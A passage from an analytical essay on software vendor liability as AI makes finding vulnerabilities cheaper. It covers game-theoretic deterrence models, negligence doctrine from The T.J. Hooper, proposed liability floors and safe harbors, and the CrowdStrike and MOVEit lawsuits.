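The clinic example also treats the chance of an attack as fixed, but attackers choose how hard to try, and they try less hard when the reward is small. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) adds this to the analysis. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a plan and the other side sees it before choosing its own.

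The defender goes first and pays for two capabilities. One is the rate m at which it finds and fixes vulnerabilities before anybody uses them. The other is the rate μ at which it ends a break-in once one has happened. The attacker then chooses how much effort a to spend searching. If each unit of effort finds vulnerabilities at rate r, the attacker wins the race with probability

r × a / (r × a + m)

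and keeps its access for an average time of 1/μ. Let v be the value of access per unit of time and c the cost of a unit of effort. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the attacker's best choice is to give up entirely when

m × μ ≥ v × r / c

AI raises r and lowers c, and both changes make attackers harder to deter. If attacking becomes ten times cheaper, the product of the two defensive rates has to increase tenfold. The defender could do this by slightly more than tripling both rates or by raising one tenfold.

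Majumdar and Chavan also worked out the defender's best budget at different attack costs. At the lowest cost they tried, the best budget left discovery at its starting level and put all the new money into faster repair. The expected time under compromise was then 0.30 units, compared with 0.79 for a defender who could invest only in discovery, and the total cost of losses and defense was 4.10, compared with 6.57. When attacks cost twice as much, the best budget put new money into both discovery and repair.

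Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration, and their subject is attacks on AI systems, so the split between discovery and repair shouldn't guide anyone's budget. The multiplication is more useful. They assume a single defender, but with ordinary software the vendor mostly controls discovery, and often only the operator can spot an intruder and shut them out. If operators take twice as long to respond, the vendor has to find flaws twice as fast to deter the same attacker. A law that made only the vendor pay would not make operators respond faster.

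In the model, defenders sometimes do best to accept some break-ins, because stopping all of them would cost more than the losses. A breach is therefore not proof that somebody was careless.

### Operators who stop patching

If the vendor had to pay for every loss, a clinic could save $20,000 by ignoring a patch and leave the vendor with the $100,000 of expected loss. This is the main economic objection to full vendor liability. At the opposite extreme, the security expert Daniel Geer believes users should bear the cost of the insecure code they run, according to The New Republic.

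Geer's rule would give operators a reason to patch, but only to protect themselves. If a breach would cost the clinic $300,000 and its patients $1.7 million, skipping the patch saves the clinic $20,000 and exposes it to only $15,000 of expected loss. The clinic will therefore skip it, even though patching would prevent $100,000 of expected harm. The rule would also do little to make vendors more careful, since the users who bear the losses can't tell which vendors are careful.

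A better solution, from Shavell's analysis of accidents that both sides can help prevent, is to make the injurer strictly liable but deny recovery to a victim who failed to take reasonable care. The vendor then has a reason to audit, because it pays for the losses of careful operators, and operators have a reason to patch, because otherwise they bear their own losses. This protects the patients only if they can also recover from a careless clinic. The objection is therefore strong against unconditional vendor liability, but not against liability that depends on the operator having patched in reasonable time.

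Even that rule leaves a problem, which is how much of a risky thing people do as opposed to how carefully they do it. Shavell calls the first the activity level and the second care. For a product, the total benefit to society is

b(y) − y × (c(x) + l(x))

where y is the number of units sold, b(y) is their value to buyers, x is the vendor's care, c(x) is the cost of making a unit and l(x) is the expected harm from it. Under strict liability the vendor charges c + l, so buyers face the full cost. Under negligence a careful vendor pays for no accidents and charges only c.

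Suppose a careful vendor's program still causes $10 million of expected harm to patients each year, or $1,000 per clinic. Under strict liability, the price rises by $1,000, and a clinic that gets only $500 of net benefit from the program goes back to a paper diary. Under negligence, the clinic keeps using the program even though the program does more harm than good there. A court can partly correct this by demanding somewhat more care than the level set by the Hand formula, which raises the price a little.

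Strict liability has the opposite weakness. A clinic that patches on time is compensated for its losses, so it has no reason to reduce its exposure in other ways, such as deleting the records of patients who left fifteen years ago or taking an old server off the internet. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can get both parties' activity levels right, because that would require each party to bear the whole loss. The choice of rule therefore depends on whether it matters more to limit the sale of risky software or how much data operators expose.

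Outside the law of defective products, US courts generally impose strict liability only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that requiring the activity to be uncommon is an error. That requirement would exclude software, which almost every business uses.

The phrase "cheapest cost avoider" can hide these differences. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) breaks it into six factors, including who can avoid the risk most cheaply, who can reduce the activity most cheaply, and who can best bear the loss. For a breach at a clinic, those might be the vendor, the clinic and a wealthy AI developer respectively. Carbonara and colleagues also point out that courts can check care much more easily than activity. A judge can find out whether a clinic installed a patch,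 but would struggle to say how many records it should have kept.

### Making the vendor pay for patching

A vendor could pay users' costs of patching its flaws instead of paying for breaches. August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security*, built a mathematical model to compare three policies. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* defines them. Under loss liability, the vendor compensates users, fully or partly, for damage from zero-day attacks, which happen before a patch exists. Under patch liability, the vendor reimburses users' patching costs when someone discovers the vulnerability before attackers exploit it. The third policy is a government standard for security during development.

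Patch liability is attractive in the clinic example. A vendor facing a $200 million bill for installation would spend $3 million on an audit. The clinics would also keep patching, since the vendor would cover the cost and a breach would still hurt them. But full reimbursement would give them little reason to keep installation costs down.

August and Tunca find that the best policy depends on how common zero-day attacks are and how much patching costs. In the short run, when the code is already written, loss liability does not improve overall welfare. In the long run, the vendor can invest in better code.

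| | What works in the long run |
| --- | --- |
| Zero-day attacks are rare | Loss liability can help, full patch liability can be optimal, and government standards can beat both |
| Zero-day attacks are common and patching is cheap | Partial patch liability works best |
| Zero-day attacks are common and patching is expensive | Neither loss liability nor patch liability is effective |

The last row is worrying in 2026, because AI helps attackers find flaws before vendors do and many operators still find patching expensive. But vendors have some control over how common zero-day attacks are. A vendor that scans its own code for known classes of flaw, with tools as good as the attackers', can remove many of these flaws before anyone else finds them. Its customers' situation is then closer to the first row, where liability does more good. A legal duty to scan could therefore make the other policies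 work better.

The policies in August and Tunca's model compensate software users for their own losses and costs. Unlike those users, patients whose records leak from a clinic can't patch the software or decide whether to buy it, so making them bear the loss would do almost nothing to prevent the next breach.

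## What care a vendor owes when scanning for flaws is cheap

In negligence, a vendor owes the care that a reasonable vendor would take in the same circumstances. The Hand formula is one way to work out what that includes, and looking at what other vendors do is another. A vendor that has never scanned its code with an AI model may argue that many of its competitors haven't either, but an American court rejected a very similar argument in 1932.

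### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio broadcasts had warned of the weather, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only one tug line supplied its boats with radios, so the owner had done no less than most of its competitors.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand, who later wrote the Hand formula, held a tug owner liable for not providing radio receivers, even though the industry had not generally adopted them. A receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and captains who heard the forecast would have taken shelter. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device, and that for some precautions "their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

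A vendor that doesn't scan is in a weaker position than the tug owner, because much of the software industry has already started scanning. Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (2026) reported in July that the number of flaws found in popular products was on pace to roughly double in a year. Schneier (2026) attributes that autumn's record numbers of patches to AI. Expense is also a poor excuse for not scanning, since Otto found a real flaw in six hours with two free models.

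The ruling also did not excuse the owner for the captains' ignorance of the coming gale, because they would have learned of it by radio. Similarly, a vendor that never looked for a flaw should not escape liability by showing that it did not know of one.

Hand wrote about devices that were available at the time, so nobody can fault a vendor for not using Mythos Preview in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to it. By late 2026, capable models were on general sale. A company that sells software for handling sensitive data and still has never scanned that software for known classes of flaw is probably not taking reasonable care.

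### From a list of flaws to a safe repair

A vendor that has run a scan still has most of the work left to do, whereas a captain who heard the forecast only had to head for harbor.

Musser (2025) wrote in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* that removing a vulnerability usually costs almost nothing once it is found, and that the difficult decision is how much to spend on looking. AI has nearly reversed this. *Mythos found the bugs. Who funds the fixes?* reports figures from Anthropic's public dashboard for May 22, 2026. Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate findings, of which outside security firms had reviewed 1,900. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects, and 97 of those vulnerabilities had been patched. A vendor with paid staff should do better than these projects, but it will still find flaws faster than it can repair them.

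AI can also write patches, though not always good ones. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* describes a 2026 study by the password-manager company 1Password of vulnerabilities that needed complicated repairs. AI models fully fixed the flaw without materially changing the program's behavior in only 26% of cases. In 53.9% of cases, they failed to fix it, added a new one, or both. 1Password concluded that checking such a patch often takes as much understanding as writing one.

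A later review criticized the study because some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work. The review found that 86% of the patches blocked the attack used in the test. But a patch can block one attack and still leave the flaw open to another, or break another part of the program, so the higher figure doesn't show that vendors can safely release AI patches without review.

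*The T.J. Hooper* therefore gives much stronger support to a duty to scan than to a duty to repair everything the scan finds. A court has to apply the Hand formula to each repair, counting review and testing as part of its cost.

### Dempsey's floor and safe harbor

Hand ruled on radios four years after the barges sank. Vendors would rather know their duties in advance, and Jim Dempsey, a policy adviser at Stanford, has proposed that Congress set them out. He argues in *Standards for Software Liability* that the existing guidelines for secure development are too vague for this purpose. The best known, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lets a developer assess its own risks, so a developer that underestimates them can justify weak precautions.

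Pell and Dempsey (2024) describe the proposal in *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability*. It begins with a floor, a list of flaws that no product should contain. The list would include default passwords, buffer overflows and path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. CISA would choose the entries from MITRE's catalogue after a public consultation, and might list anywhere from two dozen to a hundred. A vendor would be almost automatically liable for harm caused by a listed flaw in its product.

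Software is too varied for any list of flaws to be complete, so Dempsey adds a middle category for those that are harder to define or find. For these flaws, a court would ask whether the vendor had rejected a reasonable alternative design that would have cost little more.

Finally, a safe harbor would protect a vendor from liability for flaws in the middle category if it had followed a set of sound development practices. These might include fuzz testing, which feeds a program random input to try to break it, and static analysis, which examines code without running it. The safe harbor would not cover flaws on the floor.

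In every category, the vendor would pay only if an attacker had exploited the flaw and caused actual damage. Dempsey added this condition to prevent people from searching software for harmless flaws to sue over.

Dempsey wants written rules mainly because courts are slow. They took decades to develop safety standards for cars case by case, and juries don't explain their verdicts, so vendors learn little from each case. An article in Lawfare adds that vague standards lead some developers to spend too much on precautions and others too little. It suggests giving courts a list of factors to weigh, as US copyright law does for fair use.

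Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* objects that a safe harbor is of little use if a company has to go to court to prove it qualifies. This worry is reasonable for small vendors, which may not be able to afford a court case even if they would win. An agency could certify vendors in advance, but a vendor might keep its certificate after abandoning the practices that earned it.

The US government has already drafted much of a minimum standard of care. In *The MAGA Case for Software Liability*, Dempsey (2025) starts from CISA's published list of bad product practices and would require federal suppliers to attest that their products do not put user input directly into SQL queries, use default passwords or contain vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be exploiting.

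CISA's list is advice, so ignoring it is not illegal in itself, but the list is good evidence that a vendor had fair warning. So is MITRE's annual ranking of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. Fifteen weaknesses appeared in every edition from 2019 to 2023, and 21 of the 25 in the 2024 edition were also in the 2023 edition.

### Which flaws AI moves to the floor

A vendor's minimum standard of care should cover a flaw if the vendor can find it cheaply, confirm that it is real, and repair it in a standard way without damaging the product. AI has mainly made flaws cheaper to find, so it should extend that minimum to flaws that were left out only because they cost too much to find.

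| Flaw | What AI changes | Where it belongs now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SQL injection in old code | A model can check every database query for a missing prepared statement | Floor |
| Cross-site request forgery | A beginner can find one with free models, and the usual protection is a standard token | Floor |
| Buffer overflow in old C or C++ code | A model can find and trigger many of them, but not all | Floor, if a scan would have found it |
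| Logic error | A model can find many, but someone who knows the product must decide what it should allow | Middle |
| Flaw whose repair harms the product | Little, because the difficulty is in the repair | Middle |

Buffer overflows are the hardest flaws to classify. Dempsey's 2024 proposal includes them in the liability floor, but the 2025 article accepts that no reasonable amount of effort will prevent all of them in a language like C. Vendors can avoid them in new code by using a memory-safe language. Google wrote 1.5 million lines of Android 13 in one such language, Rust, and had no memory-safety problems in that code. Researchers at Google and Apple consider it impractical to rewrite all of the old code, so it would be harsh to hold a vendor automatically liable for an overflow that no available tool could have found. It would be much less harsh if an ordinary scan would have found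 it.

Musser describes a flaw whose repair harmed the product. Intel found a vulnerability in some of its processors, but the only fix was a patch that slowed them by up to 50%. Some customers thought the patch was worse than the flaw and sued. Better scanning would not have saved Intel from having to choose between leaving the flaw and slowing the processors.

AI also changes what the safe harbor should require. Dempsey named fuzz testing and static analysis in 2024, before AI scanning was cheap. If Congress had put those two practices into a statute and never updated it, a vendor could now refuse to run an AI scan and still be protected, using the defense that Hand denied to the tug owner. Whichever agency maintains the safe harbor would have to update it whenever a much better tool becomes widely available.

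### US policy from 2023 to late 2026

Making vendors liable had some official support before AI made the idea more urgent. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to draft a cybersecurity strategy, proposed making companies that assemble finished software liable when attackers exploit known, unpatched vulnerabilities. In March 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy called for legislation to "shift liability onto those entities that fail to take reasonable precautions". The strategy, to which Dempsey was responding, also proposed a safe harbor.

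The administration also tried to use the government's buying power. It required federal suppliers to attest that they followed certain development practices, and in January 2025 it ordered them to submit evidence. A false statement to the government can bring heavy penalties, so this was a limited form of vendor liability, though it did nothing for private customers.

The Trump administration has reversed most of this. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it abandoned the plan for stricter security requirements on federal software suppliers and removed parts of the January 2025 order. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the administration's March 2026 cyber strategy departs from the 2023 aim of shifting liability to developers. JD Supra's *White House unveils 2026 cyber strategy* lists "addressing liability" among the strategy's goals, but under the heading of reducing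 the burden of regulation, so the phrase more likely means reducing companies' liability than increasing it.

Since then, the government has concentrated on AI and on sharing information about flaws. *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity*, from the US think tank AEI, describes a June executive order on AI security and Gold Eagle, a vulnerability clearinghouse that the Treasury Department has run since July. A vendor that has received a report from a clearinghouse can hardly deny knowing about the flaw, so it matters a great deal whether participating companies are protected from lawsuits.

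The people and agencies behind the earlier policy have lost influence. In October, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, which Dempsey wanted to write the floor, had no visible part in the government's latest AI security project. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* that Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who at CISA had helped persuade hundreds of companies to pledge to build safer products, were continuing their work outside government. Ten days later, Geller (2026) reported in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* that Cairncross was leaving after clashes over AI security.

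As of late 2026, the White House is not pursuing vendor liability. For now, it is mostly up to the courts to decide what reasonable care requires.

### The line between a vulnerability and a bug

Micah Musser, who wrote the *Software Torts* article as a law student at New York University, agrees that vendors face too little liability, but thinks most proposals are wrong to limit liability to harm from vulnerabilities and ignore harm from other bugs.

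Musser compares two disasters that each caused losses of about $10 billion. In 2017, hackers backed by the Russian state inserted the NotPetya malware into accounting software made by Linkos Group, a Ukrainian company. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed computers around the world. CrowdStrike seems to have cut corners, whereas Linkos could hardly have stopped such capable attackers. Yet nearly all the proposals would expose Linkos to liability and excuse CrowdStrike, because no hacker was involved in CrowdStrike's failure.

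The line between a bug and a vulnerability is also hard to draw. Some bugs become vulnerabilities only in certain configurations, or only after someone works out how to exploit them. Even an unexploited vulnerability can create a lot of work. One federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with the flaw discovered in 2021 in Log4j, a widely used open-source component. Most proposals don't make clear whether a vendor would owe anything for work like that.

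Courts seldom make one party pay for another's crime, so it would be strange to make a vendor pay for an attacker's crime while excusing a vendor that caused the same loss by its own mistake.

Musser's most practical objection is to the incentives in the Solarium Commission's proposal, which would have protected vendors from liability for a vulnerability if they released a patch within 90 days of learning about it. A vendor nearing the deadline would have a strong reason to release a bad patch, because it would be liable for the vulnerability if it missed the deadline but not for ordinary bugs in the patch. AI makes this worse by giving vendors far more flaws to fix and a quick way to write poor patches.

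Uncertainty about how to define a vulnerability is a fairly small problem for known classes of flaw. Dempsey's floor lists the coding errors, so a court would not need a general definition. Because the vendor pays only after an attack, the court would also already know that someone could exploit the flaw.

The CrowdStrike comparison is harder to answer. It is a good reason to make vendors liable for careless updates too, which would also remove the incentive to rush out bad patches, but it does little to excuse a vendor that ships SQL injection. Musser also concedes that when private data is exposed, the cause is usually a vulnerability rather than another kind of bug.

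### Ruinous claims and who may sue

Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, examines what happens after a vendor is found liable. Every customer has the same code, so one flaw can harm all of them at once. The losses then spread to third parties, such as airline passengers whose flights are canceled. A few companies also dominate many software markets. Four, for example, have over half of the market for software that protects individual computers. Bankrupting a dominant vendor could therefore leave its customers less secure.

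The Solarium Commission proposed capping the damages a vendor owes at 15% of its annual revenue. If the cap applied to each claimant separately, a vendor with 425 large corporate customers could owe 6,375% of its revenue. If it applied to all claims together, the first claimants to win could use up the full amount, so claimants would rush to sue.

Musser would instead let only the vendor's customers, and a few others the vendor knew would rely on its work, sue for financial losses. Lawyers call their relationship to the vendor near-privity. Courts already apply a similar rule to professionals such as accountants, whose clients cannot easily judge their work. Musser's rule would protect open-source volunteers, who have no paying customers.

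Musser acknowledges that under this rule some victims would get nothing from the vendor. If thieves stole patients' records from a clinic, the clinic could sue the vendor but the patients could not. Musser argues that the vendor would still have a reason to be careful, because a breached business usually loses far more than any one of its customers.

But deterrence depends on the customers' total loss. In the earlier example, a breach cost a clinic $300,000 and its patients $1.7 million. A vendor that compensated the clinic only for its own losses would pay 15% of the harm. The rule works much better if the patients can recover from the clinic and the clinic can pass that cost on to the vendor.

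Dempsey argues more broadly against limits like Musser's, drawing on Judge Benjamin Cardozo's ruling in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916). Cardozo held a carmaker responsible to a driver who had bought the car from a dealer, which put the duty on the company best placed to know and control the risks. A software vendor is in much the same position. Musser's best reply is that the driver was physically injured, whereas most losses from flawed software are financial, and the economic loss rule restricts claims for those.

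Musser admits that limiting who can sue would not protect a vendor with millions of customers from ruin. Musser suggests letting such a vendor move all claims into a single compulsory class action, with damages limited to a set share of its annual profits. A court would divide the money, so nobody would gain by suing first. This deals with the risk of ruin better than limiting who can sue, and it doesn't require excluding the patients.

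Musser would also judge developers as professionals, which would give more weight to normal industry practice. A developer who followed that practice would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, and a jury could override the presumption only in exceptional cases. This could have protected vendors who didn't scan with AI while few others did, but it will protect them less as scanning spreads. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, expects automatically finding and fixing flaws to become a normal part of software development.

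### A vendor with 5,000 flaws

Suppose a vendor of hospital scheduling software scans its code and confirms 5,000 flaws. It repairs the worst 500 in three months and then stops. Six months later, attackers use one of the remaining 4,500 to break into a hospital. In the invented figures below, each repair costs $2,000, including review and testing, and each break-in causes $2 million of harm.

| Flaws | Yearly chance that attackers use each one | Cost of repairing the group | Expected yearly loss if left alone |
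| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst 500 | 1% | $1 million | $10 million |
| Next 1,500 | 0.2% | $3 million | $6 million |
| Last 3,000 | 0.01% | $6 million | $600,000 |

The vendor was right to start with the worst 500 flaws, and it could reasonably leave the last 3,000, because repairing them would cost ten times the expected yearly loss. But it should not have stopped before repairing the next 1,500. At its earlier pace, it would have fixed 1,000 of these by the time of the attack, so it is liable in negligence if the attackers used one of those 1,000. If they used one of the other 500, the hospital would have to show that a reasonable vendor would have worked faster.

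The vendor's list of 5,000 flaws would be the hospital's best evidence. This could discourage vendors from scanning, particularly under a rule like the Solarium Commission's, where the duty to patch begins when the vendor learns of a flaw. After 90 days, this vendor would have had to answer for 4,500 unpatched flaws, while a competitor that never scanned would have had none to answer for. Treating the failure to scan as careless in itself removes that advantage. The competitor's customers could show what a scan would have found by testing the old code with a model from that time.

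Dempsey's floor would change the result for some of the 3,000 minor flaws. Suppose 200 of them are SQL injection flaws in rarely used parts of the program. Repairing them would cost $400,000 and prevent $40,000 of expected loss a year. Musser warns that fixed rules like this force vendors to spend money on flaws that pose little danger. But under Dempsey's floor, a vendor pays only when attackers exploit a flaw and cause harm, so it can leave these flaws alone and compensate the occasional victim. Musser's warning would be stronger if a regulator fined vendors for every listed flaw.

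If the safe harbor required only a scan and a sensible ranking, this vendor would qualify despite abandoning 1,500 repairs that were worth making. It should therefore also require vendors to repair serious flaws within a set time. The deadline must leave time to review the patches. If half of the 1,500 flaws needed complicated repairs and the vendor released AI-written patches for them without review, then at the failure rate in 1Password's study, about 400 of the 750 patches would leave the flaw in place, add a new one, or both.

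## What happens when customers and victims sue the vendor

A vendor can be careless and still owe its victims nothing. In the United States, a customer must first overcome the licence's limits on liability. The economic loss rule is another obstacle for anyone who lost only money. A claimant who wants to avoid proving carelessness must persuade the court that software is a product. Victims who aren't customers must show that the vendor owed them a duty, and every claimant must show that the vendor, and not only the thief, caused the loss.

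Few cases last long enough for a court to test all of this. Most rulings that make the news are on motions to dismiss, where the judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then allow the claim. In a settlement, the two sides agree on an amount they prefer to further litigation, which depends on legal fees as well as on fault. A judgment does decide who was right, but judgments about bad software are rare, and the vendor won one of the best known.

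### What a licence cap does to a vendor's incentives

In the 1990s the construction company M.A. Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. But its licence capped its liability at the price of the program. The Washington Supreme Court enforced that cap in 2000, so a vendor can keep its cap even if it knew about the flaw.

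Vendors defend liability caps as a fair division of risk between businesses. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay mainly about AI developers, argues that contracts are the best way for parties who deal with each other to divide foreseeable losses, and that ordinary software should keep its existing protection. Price is a good argument for caps. A vendor seldom knows what a failure would cost each customer, so if it had to cover every loss in full, a florist's fee would help pay for an airline's outages. The airline knows its own potential losses and can insure against them.

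The argument is much weaker when the vendor can remove the risk cheaply. In the example of the 10,000 clinics, 100 breaches a year at $2 million each do $200 million of harm. If each clinic pays $5,000 a year for the program and the licence caps liability at one year's fee, the vendor expects to pay only $500,000 a year for those breaches, so it has no financial reason to spend $3 million on the audit that would prevent them. If it had to pay in full, it would do the audit and charge each clinic $300 more.

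Raising the cap would be enough to fix this. The vendor in this example would save money by doing the audit if the cap were above $30,000 per breach, which is six times the yearly fee. That amount is only 1.5% of the harm, but a small clinic could not negotiate a cap that high.

### How Delta got around the cap, for now

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta Air Lines sued for about $500 million. The case is a good test of whether a big customer can recover more than a liability cap allows, because Delta has tried two legal claims that a cap may not limit.

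Many US courts refuse to let a contract excuse gross negligence. In Georgia, where Delta sued, that means failing to take even the care that an inattentive person would take. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta alleges that CrowdStrike barely tested the update and sent it to everyone at once instead of in stages. On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let the gross negligence claim go ahead. The judge relied on Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have exposed the error, and on a public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong".

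The other route is computer trespass, which means entering someone's computer without permission. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike installed the update without its knowledge or consent, through a "back door" that CrowdStrike had promised not to create. According to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*, CrowdStrike replied that its subscription agreement authorized it to access and update Delta's machines. If Delta's allegation is true, CrowdStrike went beyond what the contract allowed, and it is harder to argue that the contract's cap should apply.

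Reports disagree about how many of Delta's other claims survived. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* says most of the claims can proceed, whereas Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says the judge dismissed the claims for product liability and deceptive practices. Either way, Delta still has to prove its allegations. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the company either to win outright or to pay "single-digit millions", which would be less than 2% of what Delta wants.

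A trespass claim will rarely help the victim of a hack, since the intruder was the attacker, not the vendor. Vendors that install patches automatically could face such a claim, so they should make sure that their customers have clearly agreed to automatic installation.

AI could make a real difference to claims of gross negligence. A vendor that never ran a cheap scan for SQL injection looks a lot like one that never tried an update on one computer. Its lawyers would point to its other security work, which would probably be enough in most cases, because even modest care defeats a claim of gross negligence. A vendor that scanned its code, saw the flaw near the top of the results and shipped anyway would have a much harder time defending itself.

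### Losing money and nothing else

People who never accepted the licence are not bound by its cap, but the economic loss rule may still limit their claims. The rationale for the rule is that a disappointed buyer should have bargained for better terms. The US Supreme Court applied it in 1986 to ship turbines that had damaged only themselves, so the ships' operators could recover only what their contracts provided. That reasoning fits Mortenson, which could have bought different software or insisted on a warranty, but not a clinic's patients.

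States apply the rule differently to stolen data. After thieves took card numbers from the retailer TJX, banks sued over the fraudulent charges they had to cover. In 2009 a federal appeals court, applying Massachusetts law, rejected their negligence claim because the banks had lost only money. In 2018 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court let a negligence claim proceed against the hospital group UPMC. Thieves had stolen the records of 62,000 current and former UPMC employees and used some of them to file false tax returns. The court held that the rule did not apply because an employer that collects such data has a duty to protect it, independent of any contract.

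Both rulings decided whether the case could proceed, and both defendants held the stolen data themselves. A vendor whose customers run the software on their own servers can argue that it collected no one's data, so even the Pennsylvania ruling may not apply to it.

The cap and the economic loss rule are harder to defend together than separately. In the clinic example, the cap limits the clinic's recovery to $5,000. If the economic loss rule also bars the patients' claims, the vendor pays a quarter of 1% of the harm it could have prevented. Calling this a bargain between businesses ignores the patients, who bear most of the loss and never agreed to the terms. A reader of the Hyperdimensional essay raised the same objection, asking how contracts help an outsider injured by a developer's carelessness. The essay suggests that contracts could include compensation for outsiders, but a vendor has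 little reason to offer it if outsiders cannot sue.

Easier attacks don't weaken the economic loss rule, because it depends on the kind of loss, not its likelihood. But they may produce more cases that fall outside the rule because the loss is not purely financial, such as when an attack shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient dies waiting for treatment.

### Is software a product?

Strict liability applies to products, which US courts have usually taken to mean physical things. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential 1998 summary of the law, lets judges treat other things as products if people distribute and use them in much the same way as physical products. Software built into a car or a pacemaker is easy to classify as a product, but a program that a clinic downloads or uses over the internet is harder to classify.

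In April, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, warned companies that the nearly fifty years in which contract law governed almost all software disputes are ending. Its main evidence is two recent trials that social media companies lost. It also expects that a judge who has extended product law to software will be reluctant to then dismiss the case because the injury was intangible. If so, victims who persuade a court to treat software as a product may also find it easier to get past the economic loss rule. But the group was writing about suits by grieving parents, who get a more sympathetic hearing than people whose records have leaked. Hyperdimensional gives a similar example, in which Snap had to answer claims that a feature displaying users' speed had encouraged reckless driving and led to crashes.

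Proving that code is a product might help a claimant less than expected, because strict liability for a bad design overlaps with negligence. The test in the 1998 Restatement is whether the maker had a reasonable alternative, and prepared statements are an obvious one for SQL injection. A claimant could also argue that one unprotected query in a program that protects all the others is a manufacturing defect, for which a maker is liable however careful it was. The vendor would reply that every copy contains the same query, so no copy departed from the design. AI doesn't affect whether code counts as a product, though it may help a claimant's expert show where a safer version would have differed.

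### Strangers and criminals

American courts seldom require anyone to protect a stranger from a criminal. A vendor can therefore argue that it had no duty to the patients and that, in any event, the thief caused their losses.

The reply comes from an older Restatement, published in the 1960s, under which a crime does not excuse a careless defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the conduct careless. This rule closely fits an SQL injection flaw, because such a flaw mostly does nothing until somebody attacks it, and the risk of attack is therefore the main reason to remove it.

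This is the barrier that AI lowers most. A vendor could once reasonably argue that criminals were unlikely to find one bad query in a little-known program. That argument is hard to make now that a break-in costs about $50.

More attacks also create a problem for victims, who have to show that the breach they are suing over caused their loss. Someone whose Social Security number has leaked from five companies may be unable to tell which leak led to a fraudulent loan. If AI doubles the number of breaches, victims will have more trouble tracing a loss to one of them, even though it will be easier to show that the attack was foreseeable.

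### MOVEit: one flaw and more than a hundred defendants

The lawsuits over MOVEit Transfer, a program for sending large files, involve most of these problems. Between May 27 and May 31, 2023, the criminal group Clop used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit to copy personal data from the servers of businesses and governments. The attack prompted the FBI and CISA's alert about SQL injection.

Clop had carried out a very similar attack in December 2020, when it used a set of flaws that included SQL injection to break into customers of Accellion, the maker of an older file-transfer program. Accellion agreed in January 2022 to pay $8.1 million to settle claims by people whose data had leaked, but the litigation continued, and a court was still issuing rulings in September 2025. The offer shows that Accellion saw some risk in continuing to fight the claims, but it is weak evidence of what a court would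 have made it pay. The attack is more useful to the MOVEit claimants than the settlement, because it gave Progress Software, the maker of MOVEit, more than two years' public notice that criminals were attacking this kind of program through this class of flaw.

Many of the victims had no direct dealings with Progress. The software company Nuance used MOVEit, and about 1.2 million patients of its health care customers were affected. These patients dealt with doctors, whose employers dealt with Nuance, which dealt with Progress.

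The suits went to one federal judge in Massachusetts, Allison Burroughs, for pretrial proceedings. The defendants first argued that the victims had suffered no injury concrete enough to sue over. In December 2024 Burroughs ruled that most of the victims had. The next ruling, on test claims against Progress and a few representative users, "substantially" narrowed the case, according to Dinzeo's *Progress, users beat some US claims in MOVEit case* (2025), but key negligence claims survived against Progress, four groups of direct users, and those users' clients. The court also found it "plausible" that the direct users had failed to take reasonable measures to protect the data, according to *Court Responds to Defendants’ Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint* (2025), a notice from Hagens Berman, a law firm on the victims' side.

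Burroughs dismissed more claims in January 2026. By the middle of the year, the court had thrown out all or part of 23 of the 33 test claims, according to a quarterly report by Progress Software (2026). No court has yet decided whether Progress was careless. The parties were due to begin arguing in August over whether the victims could sue as a class, and Progress did not expect the litigation to end within twelve months.

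### Who has paid so far

In the meantime, organizations that used MOVEit, or whose data passed through it, have been agreeing to pay.

| Defendant | Settlement | People affected | Average per person | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Student Clearinghouse | $9.95 million | 1.5 million | $6.63 | Final approval, May 2025 |
| Nuance | $8.5 million | 1.2 million | $7.08 | Proposed in 2025, with a final hearing set for March 2026 |
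| Union Bank and Trust | About $2.4 million | 204,291 | $11.75 | Proposed, March 2026 |
| Bank of America and Ernst & Young | $2.5 million | About 198,000 | $12.63 | Proposed, April 2026 |

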